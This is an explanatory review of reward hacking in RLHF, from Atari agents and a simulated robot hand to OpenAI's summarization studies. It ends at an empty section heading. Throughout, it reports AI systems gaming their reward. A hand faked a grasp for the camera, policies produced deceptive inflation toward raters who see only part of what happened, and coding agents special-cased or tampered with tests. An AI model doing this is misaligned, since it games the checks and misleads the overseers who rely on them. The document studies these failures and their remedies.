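# Reward-model exploitation in RLHF, between the game agents and the coding agents

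## Rewards, reward models and the ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare outputs from the system, a neural network learns to predict which ones they will choose, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that the network scores highly. This network is called the *reward model*, or in some papers the preference model. It only approximates human judgement, so a system can raise its score with outputs that people do not want. Exploiting a reward model in this way is one form of reward hacking.

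*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern form of RLHF for video games and simulated robots. Within two years researchers at OpenAI had applied it to language models, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous. Developers now use it alongside other methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one stage of a longer process that also includes training on rewards a program can compute, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem.

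### A reward and its stand-in

Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table as a task with no obvious reward function. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to do it anyway. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns camera images into arm movements. After each attempt the robot receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The engineer wants a clean table, but no sensor measures cleanliness, so the engineer writes a program that counts the crumbs in the camera image and gives more reward the fewer it finds.

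That score is a *proxy reward*, the number that training raises as a stand-in for what the engineer wants. For a while, raising the score also serves the engineer's goal, since a robot that wipes the table leaves fewer crumbs in view. But a robot that slides a newspaper over the crumbs also brings the count to zero. Both behaviours earn the same reward, so if using the newspaper takes less effort or the policy happens to find it first, the policy will settle on it. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended task. A related term, *overoptimization*, refers to the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

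The engineer could patch the program to penalize newspapers, and then tea towels. RLHF instead uses human comparisons, because people who could never write the formula can still look at two tables and point to the cleaner one. People cannot compare every attempt, since reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of their agents' interactions and trained a network to predict their judgments of the rest.

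### How RLHF works, step by step

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule for choosing a text *y* in reply to a prompt *x*. RLHF starts from a model that already writes fluently, usually one fine-tuned on human-written examples. Each reply gets one score, after it is complete.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first gathered candidate summaries of each of a set of Reddit posts from the current policy, the starting policy and other sources, including the people who wrote the posts. Paid raters then compared pairs of summaries for the same post and picked the better one.

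Raters usually compare outputs instead of scoring them because consistent scoring is harder. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people could not give consistent fine-grained scores. Raters in that study instead chose the best of four texts, which made better use of the time they spent reading each prompt. Choosing between two later became the usual form. A comparison records which output the rater preferred but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rater always values one kind of output at 1. The rater values a second kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merit in the other 60% and values it at 0. The second kind averages 4 but loses most of its comparisons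 with the first.

Next, the developers fit the reward model. They typically take a copy of the language model, give it a new final layer that outputs a single number *r*, and adjust it until its numbers account for the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For two outputs A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it puts the probability that a rater chooses A at

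$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. As Lambert points out, this means that a reward of 5 tells us nothing until we know what other outputs get. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

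Fitting means making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater chose the other, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. At a gap of 5, the plain formula predicts that raters will choose the lower-scoring output only about once in 150 comparisons, but real people make careless mistakes more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the predicted rate to about one in 18.

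In the last stage, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. This repeats many times, and no person needs to take part. Some teams keep collecting comparisons on the policy's newest outputs and refit the reward model during training. A reward model that is not refit while the policy trains against it is called *frozen*.

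### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Developers seldom train on the reward model's score alone. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty and trained on

$$\text{penalized reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log\left[\,\pi(y|x) \,/\, \rho(y|x)\,\right],$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to reply *y*, $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Say training has made some reply 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and the reply has to earn at least that much extra from the reward model to be worth the move.

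The average of the logarithm in that formula, taken over the trained policy's replies, is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the two policies. It measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's, in units called nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the starting policy answered yes and no equally often and the trained one answers yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the trained policy writes only replies from a set that made up 1% of the starting policy's outputs, and keeps their relative proportions the same, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

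Ziegler and colleagues used this *KL penalty* to keep the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are somewhat reliable. In their style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models in training often end up writing nonsense that scores well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows mathematically that the penalty works if the errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are common enough to matter, some policies can reach arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the starting model.

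A simpler way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The model writes *n* replies to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The divergence from ordinary sampling is close to $\log n - (n-1)/n$ (exactly that if no reply can turn up twice, and at most that otherwise). This gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and about 3.2 for best-of-64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* calculates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per prompt, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. Modest values of *n* can still work well. OpenAI reports that best-of-64 beat the reinforcement-learning version of WebGPT, its web-browsing question answerer.

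Best-of-*n* is also useful to researchers because it shows that reward hacking can arise just from sampling several replies and picking the one with the highest score. This favours both good replies and replies that the reward model overrates. The larger *n* is, the more chances an overrated reply has to be picked.

### Reward-model error and rater error

The robot now has a reward model instead of a crumb counter. Raters compared photographs of tables, and in most pairs the cleaner table was also the shinier one, so the reward model learned to score shine. The robot learns to coat the table in cooking oil, which any rater who saw the result would reject. This is a *reward-model error*, a difference between the reward model's score and how the human raters would judge the result.

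Now suppose that the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, but every photograph shows the table from directly above. The robot learns to push the crumbs under the plates, where the raters cannot see them, and they choose its tables every time. This is a *rater error*, a difference between what the raters prefer and what the designers want. Casper and colleagues describe a real example, in which a simulated robotic hand learned to move between the raters and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

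Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make the same distinction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They measured the damage from a mismatch between the reward model and the labels, and say their study's main limitation is that it omits the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Casper and colleagues also divide the problems of RLHF into those with human feedback, the reward model and the policy. The policy problems include learning the wrong lesson from correct rewards, which is a different failure from exploiting incorrect ones.

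The two errors call for different repairs. Reward-model error tends to grow as training goes on. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better among the outputs that raters compared, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then produce answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them. New comparisons on these overlong answers can correct the error. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But if the raters themselves prefer padded answers, more comparisons only make the reward model better at predicting that preference.

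Rater error is also harder to detect. The obvious way to check a trained policy is to ask the raters who supplied the comparisons whether they prefer its outputs. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". A good result shows that the policy has fitted the raters' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what the researchers care about. Finding the raters' errors takes someone who looks harder than they did or knows more. Even unlimited time may not be enough. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

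Raters disagree even when they are closely instructed and monitored. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of comparisons, but a preference that most raters share does not, and a policy can find and exploit it.

### Three graders and one question

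A *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. The game-playing agents of the 2010s trained on scores that a programmer had written, and one agent in a boat race circled for bonus points instead of finishing the course. From about 2019 to 2023, the typical grader for a language model was a reward model. Coding agents now train largely on *verifiable rewards*, which a program computes, most often by running a test suite. Some of them have learned *special-casing*, which means writing code that returns the answers the tests expect instead of solving the problem.

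These episodes are similar enough that people often attribute them to the same mechanism. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that human preferences, AI judges' verdicts and automated tests all reduce a rich human goal to a crude score, and that strong training exploits whatever the score leaves out. But "the same mechanism" can mean at least three things.

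It can mean that the *same pressure* was present in each period, with training optimizing hard for an imperfect proxy until higher proxy scores no longer reflected progress toward the goal. Evidence for this would be that, in each period, the score kept rising during training after true quality had started to fall.

A stronger claim, which seems less obvious, is that the proxies were wrong because of the *same source of error*. A test suite computes exactly what its author wrote, so it can't mispredict what raters would say, as a reward model can. It can still omit something its author wanted. Which lessons from RLHF carry over to code depends partly on whether such an omission belongs with rater error or needs its own category.

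It can also mean the *same kind of act* by the policy. Drifting towards longer answers because they score a little better is quite different from editing the test file, even if both raise the reward. Wang and colleagues separate four levels of exploitation, from surface features such as length, through shortcuts in reasoning and the evaluator's blind spots, to tampering with the tests or tools that produce the score. We cannot tell from similar curves whether these are one behaviour at different strengths or several behaviours that share a name. A more direct experiment would train a model to exploit one grader and then check whether it also exploits a grader it has not seen.

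## Game agents and the first learned reward models, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target as it came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

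The boat exploited a scoring rule that a programmer had written and the game applied correctly, with no reward model involved. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy and thought a very small amount might have kept the boat from circling. In the same post, OpenAI warned that if a neural network learns the reward, the result may have "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no reasonable goal. Within six months, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had evidence for both the remedy and the warning.

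### Rewards learned from short clips

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari video games and eight simulated robotics tasks without letting them see the true reward. In the Atari games they even blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one "in which better things happen". A typical choice took them three to five seconds. The reward model learned to give a number to each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers,

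$$r_{\text{clip}} = \sum_{t} \hat{r}(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ stands for the last few frames on the screen at moment *t*. (In the robotics tasks, the robot's action counted too.) The sums for two clips then went into the Bradley–Terry formula as $r_A$ and $r_B$.

The method could teach goals that are hard to write down. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

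The Atari games also let the researchers check whether a rising predicted reward meant better play, because they could see the game score and the agents couldn't. Later papers call a trusted score of this kind a *gold reward*. The researchers could also use the score to replace the contractors with a *synthetic rater*, a program that always prefers the clip that earned more points. Its preferences match the score exactly, so if an agent trained on its answers still exploits the reward model, rater error can't be the reason.

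### Pong without winning

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, so the reward model got no feedback on anything the agent learned later. On Pong, a table-tennis game in which a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

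The comparisons in this test came from the synthetic rater, which would always have chosen a clip of a won point over a clip of a rally, so the fault lay in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, and that a model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. Those clips could have taught the model that missing is bad, but not much about scoring.

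*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) adds that a reward model can overestimate the reward in situations where it has had no feedback. Training then pushes the agent towards situations where the reward is overestimated. Leike and colleagues already called the Pong case reward hacking and blamed it on stopping the human feedback too early.

### The hand in front of the camera

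The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from the same project. The evaluators saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

A reward model that scored the false grasp highly was therefore predicting the evaluators' judgments correctly. This was a rater error, and more comparisons from the same camera would not have removed it. OpenAI reports that the team instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to judge depth.

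In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) likewise attribute the hand's behavior to inaccurate human feedback. They mention separately that a reward model may generalize poorly.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general case, in which raters see only part of what happened. RLHF can then favour *deceptive inflation*, behaviour whose results the raters systematically overestimate, or *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a worse result so that raters won't underestimate it. In one example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. A short log is enough for a successful installation, and the person would prefer one. But if the person is too sceptical of short logs, the agent learns to print a long one.

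### Freezing a reward model that had worked

In the Pong test, the reward model had seen only early play. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a harder test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), using frozen reward models that had already trained a successful agent.

The researchers used nine Atari games. Three of them, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are difficult because an agent that explores at random rarely earns points, so the agents began by imitating recordings of an expert game tester. They then trained for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, a rater compared random pairs of 1.7-second clips from that play, and the researchers trained the reward model further on all the comparisons gathered so far. The fullest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them collected before the first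 round. The number collected per round then fell from roughly 50 to about 5 as training went on.

Most runs used a synthetic rater. The agents outscored agents trained only by imitation in at least seven of the nine games, and they played better than people in Pong and the driving game Enduro.

Ibarz and colleagues list four reasons why an agent might still play badly. The reward model may not fit the comparisons, the agent may fail to maximize the reward, the raters may make mistakes, or the raters may want something other than points. Using a synthetic rater removes the last two. When the researchers plotted the learned rewards against the game score, the models trained on synthetic comparisons followed the score reasonably well in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps.

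The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model had changed during training, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviour that greatly raised the predicted reward while its game score collapsed. The published plots show one run for each of these three games, with the predicted reward and the game score moving apart as training continues. From 2022 onwards, researchers fitted equations to similar curves for language models.

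Part of the weakness comes from how the reward model learns from clips. The model scores a clip by summing the rewards within it, so a comparison shows which clip deserved more reward but not which moment earned it. If picking up a key is worth 100 points, for example, a model that rewards approaching the key may fit the comparisons nearly as well as one that rewards picking it up. An agent could then collect reward by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and they say this makes a model exploitable in games where an agent can take advantage of badly timed rewards.

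Two other features of the data made the problem worse. Comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much, which makes it hard to learn how much different events are worth. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that in many pairs neither clip contains any, which leaves fewer comparisons that show what earns points.

### How fresh comparisons closed the loopholes

The earlier agents had also trained on imperfect reward models, but their exploits did not last. Ibarz and colleagues explain that once an exploit takes up a significant share of the agent's play, it appears in the clips sent to the rater.

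If half of all clips now show the agent dancing back and forth in front of the key, three quarters of random pairs will include at least one such clip. If the other clip shows the agent scoring, the dance loses the comparison. If nothing happens in the other clip, the two tie, which still trains the reward model to score the dance no higher than doing nothing. After the next update, the dance earns less reward, so the agent has less reason to repeat it.

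Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs chosen to fool it. Here the agent supplies those inputs, because training pushes it toward whatever the reward model overrates most. This may be why a few comparisons per round were enough late in training.

Exploits still occurred in some runs with fresh comparisons, where the score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the researchers had mixed wrong answers into the rater's choices. But reward hacking persisted only when they froze the feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reproduces one of the Atari plots, points out that this kind of feedback only corrects behaviour that has already happened. In a video game, the delay loses the agent some points. But the paper also gives the example of emails that a personal assistant should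 never write. Preventing those requires a reward model that is accurate about situations the agent has never visited.

Good play also did not prove that the reward model had learned the game. The freezing experiment both stopped the feedback and brought in a new agent, and later work suggests that the new agent matters. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model did worse. After long training, nearly all the clips showed good running, and the researchers suspect that this left the reward model with too little evidence about poor running, which is how a new agent starts.

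McKinney and colleagues could see the reward model's errors directly in a small two-room environment. The original agent mostly stayed in one room, and the reward model gave spuriously high rewards in the other. Averaging five reward models reduced these spurious rewards, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The researchers caution that their environments are simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

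In the simple grid worlds of *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward differed substantially from the true one, but agents trained on either did almost equally well. In a changed environment with an object that destroys the goal, a learned reward would have led the agent to that object, and the true return would have been zero.

Human raters were a separate difficulty in some of Ibarz and colleagues' runs, which used contractors who knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Agents trained on the contractors' feedback did clearly worse than those trained with a synthetic rater in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though the contractors kept supplying new comparisons throughout. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes off no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they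 cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit on the restart.

Some of this was error rather than a difference in preferences. The contractors gave wrong answers in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Exploits of written and learned rewards

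Ibarz and colleagues remark that agents can exploit hard-coded reward functions in the same way as learned ones. The boat in CoastRunners and the frozen-reward agent in Montezuma's Revenge both found behaviour that their score overrated, and training reinforced it, but the scores were wrong for different reasons. The rule in CoastRunners worked as programmed, giving points for targets and none for progress around the course. The reward model in Montezuma's Revenge gave high scores to play that its rater would have rejected.

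A recent experiment suggests that the remedy also works for hand-written rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward that agents are known to exploit, such as a traffic reward based on average speed, which can lead cars to block highway on-ramps. The method trains an agent on the written reward and collects comparisons of its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. It then fits a correction to the reward and repeats the process.

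When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, it can be fixed by raising the score of the behaviour the rater preferred or lowering the score of the other. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that written rewards mostly err by scoring behaviour too highly. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it needed substantially fewer comparisons to train good agents than learning a reward from scratch did. The comparisons came from a simulated rater, as in most of the Atari runs, so the result applies to feedback that reflects the true goal apart from random noise.

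## Summaries that copied and summaries that broke down, 2019 to 2020

When OpenAI took reward models from video games to text, summarization became its main test. In the first study, published by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, the policy learned to copy sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize, and the raters liked the results far more than the researchers did. In the second, published in 2020 by Stiennon and colleagues, an overlapping team, policies trained too hard against the reward model wrote summaries that the raters rejected.

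### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and used two collections of text. TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") contains Reddit posts with short summaries by the people who posted them, and CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles with highlights written by people at the news sites. For the main model on each collection, raters from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries 60,000 times. Ziegler and colleagues instructed the raters to look for useful, accurate summaries that made sense on their own, and to mark down summaries that included information that was not in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

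The copying developed even though the team retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy trained, using new comparisons of the policy's latest summaries. In Atari games, new comparisons of this kind had closed the loopholes that agents found.

The table below shows how often each model copied a whole sentence from its source, based on figures in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). It also shows how many summaries out of 30 the researchers found accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement. The "supervised" models learned to imitate the human-written summaries.

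| Summaries from | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| RLHF only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The policy trained only with RLHF copied selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. When the source opened with a greeting such as "hello" or a label such as "Winner:", those rates fell to 0.2% and 1.4%. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers". But GPT-2 had also skipped such openings before any fine-tuning, so the researchers could not show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

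The raters preferred this policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the policy's summaries to those from the model that had supervised training first and copied much less. Only *lead-3*, an untrained rule that copies the first three sentences of the source, beat the policy on both collections. The raters preferred it for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

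### Were the raters wrong?

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any fine-tuning, and those summaries were accurate. Only 6 in 30 of its summaries were accurate overall, so a copied summary would often have been the only accurate one among the four shown to a rater. In that case the raters would have been following their instructions, and the fault would lie with the researchers, who had not asked for anything that ruled out copying.

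The second explanation is that the raters used copying as a shortcut. Seeing that a sentence appears in the source takes much less time than checking whether a paraphrase is true. OpenAI describes the raters' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." The raters also chose copied text over the human-written summaries, which Ziegler and colleagues had found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. A preference for accuracy did not explain that choice, so the researchers thought something like this shortcut had to be involved.

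On either explanation, the reward model had predicted the raters' preferences correctly, since they chose the copied summaries again when they judged the finished policy. Fresh comparisons did not help because each new batch trained the reward model to favor copying.

The quality checks were poorly suited to catching a shortcut. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and it removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the summaries in those questions came from GPT-2 before fine-tuning. As the policy changed, copied text became common in the real questions but not in the test questions, so a rater could judge it carelessly and still pass. Answers were also due within about 30 minutes, which left little time for other checks.

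Agreement rates give a little more evidence of a shortcut. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, two researchers made the same choice 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. This pattern would appear if the raters shared a rule that the researchers did not. However, the estimates that involve researchers have a margin of about 5 points, and the paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and raters, a figure apparently taken from the wrong row of its table.

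The 2020 study is a better test because its raters had much more training. On news articles, they too preferred lead-3 to the human-written highlights, rating it 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the highlights. Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake and checked a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, lead-3 had won by at least 3 points. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The news sites had often written the highlights for readers who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable. Much of the 2019 preference for copied news text over the highlights was therefore probably not an error either.

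In 2019, the raters preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the Reddit post's own summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. In three examples they published, a summary made of the post's first two sentences scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy each time, but 3, 1 and 2 for overall quality. The posts' own summaries scored 6, 6 and 7 for overall quality. News articles usually open with their main point, but one of these Reddit posts opened with the writer's age and her boss's age.

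The two Reddit results are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 team had filtered out many of the worst human-written summaries. The 2019 collection included one that read, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which almost any accurate summary would beat. Even so, the case for rater error is fairly strong for Reddit posts and weak for news articles.

### Copying without careless raters

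If models copy because it is an easy way to be accurate, they should also copy when no human rates the summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers on a reward from a model that estimates whether a summary follows from its source. With a weak KL penalty, the share of news summaries that passed this check rose from 64% to 95%. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose only from 69% to 75%, and the same share for Reddit posts rose from 91% to 93%.

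A reward for accuracy therefore does encourage copying, but the effect was small in these experiments. One likely reason is that Roit and colleagues started from models that had already learned to summarize. The 2019 policy that had supervised training before RLHF had also learned to summarize first, and it copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. GPT-2 without that training paraphrased badly, so copying was the easiest way for it to please the raters.

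Copying can also come from reward-model error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on comparisons from the 2020 Reddit study, where raters' preferred summaries copied slightly more than the rejected ones. After RLHF, the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post, allowing for gaps, had doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues say that training dramatically amplified a slight preference.

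The doubling probably overstates the change, because the summaries also became about twice as long, and a longer summary will share more characters with its source. But the experiment does show that averaging the scores of several reward models, one proposed remedy, can fail. The researchers used five models, hoping that each would make different mistakes. Averaging had worked for McKinney and colleagues in their two-room environment, but here all five models had learned to associate copying with quality, so the average rewarded copying too.

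### How the labelling changed in 2020

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the 2019 raters had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average. For the second study, the team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the reward for speed. During paid training, new raters saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room or on video calls, and the team dismissed the worst performers.

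Stiennon and colleagues also had raters write down what they understood from each summary, without seeing the original post, before comparing the two. They found that this brought out ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the post. It would also expose a copied opening that was true but told the reader little. The new instructions ranked conveying the essence of the post above clarity and accuracy. The researchers also sent out comparisons in large batches instead of collecting them continuously, which gave them time to check the answers.

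By the end, the raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Wholesale copying did not return. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that appeared in the same order in the post. For their 6.7-billion-parameter model, the share was 61% after pretraining, 49% after supervised training and 46% after RLHF. In a smaller model, RLHF raised it from 49% to 53%. The raters preferred the larger model's summaries after RLHF to the human-written ones about 70% of the time.

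Better labelling cannot be credited with the whole improvement, because the team also used larger models, started the policies from supervised training, and stopped training on news articles. In 2019, with the old raters, starting from a supervised model was enough to reduce copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%.

In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) points out that the same raters supplied the training comparisons and judged the final summaries, an overlap that Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. The 2020 team partly addressed this problem by comparing the raters' verdicts with its own. In the main Reddit evaluation, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. If the policy had merely learned preferences peculiar to the raters, they should have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers.

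### Training harder against the reward model

The 2020 study trained each policy against a frozen reward model. nostalgebraist found this puzzling, since Christiano and colleagues had reported in 2017 that training against a frozen reward model produced bizarre behaviour, including a Pong agent that rallied without playing to win. A commenter suggested that the 2020 study's KL penalty explained the different results, because the 2017 paper did not mention one.

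The 2019 study had already given some idea of what the penalty prevented. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without it, using a program that detects positive sentiment to supply the reward. The policy answered different prompts with almost the same string of meaningless words, which the program rated 99.97% positive. In a separate run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training drove the reward down while keeping the text fluent. The policy wrote only sexually explicit text, which the raters had instructions to reject.

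Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the strength of the penalty from policy to policy. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The team plotted how often the raters preferred the policy's summaries alongside how often the reward model predicted they would.

Light optimization improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from their starting point, predicted preference kept rising, but actual human preference lagged and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so raters tended to prefer the lower-scoring summaries.

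OpenAI reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones, which may explain why quality peaked there. Up to that point, the reward model's scores were not much higher than those it gave the best text in its training data. Higher scores required text unlike almost anything in that data, where there were no comparisons to correct the model's errors. The main policies in the study ended training 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, while the most heavily optimized policy with published summaries had moved 250 nats.

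One of that policy's summaries is about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether he is too old. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Three question marks follow, then a complaint about harm to his "long term fitness progress" and a crude demand to change "this" policy, ending in "pls". The man had not mentioned logistics and was not refusing to start.

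The policy used nearly the same template for other posts. In one summary, a landlord "stubbornly" postpones repairing a fridge, and in another, a roommate "stubbornly" keeps pocketing a guest's rent. Many of the summaries mention a reasonable compromise that somebody has already tried, and most end by begging for help in misspelled English. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the policy was still responding to its input, but in a style that the reward model scored highly whatever the post was about.

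Part of that style probably came from the data. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and many of them asked for advice. The researchers tested whether their reward models had learned to reward such requests even where they did not belong. They added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. A later reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher in about 66% of cases, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in about 26%. If a reward model gives even a small bonus for asking for advice, a policy under strong pressure to raise its score could easily learn to end every summary that way.

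The error was in the reward model, which scored these summaries highly even though the raters marked them down. In 2019, the raters had approved of the copies. The gymnastics summary therefore has more in common with the frozen-reward failures in Atari than with the same company's copying policy from a year earlier. New comparisons could have taught the reward model to reject the template, but in the 2019 case they would have strengthened the copying for as long as the raters kept choosing copies.

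### The same test with a hand-written score

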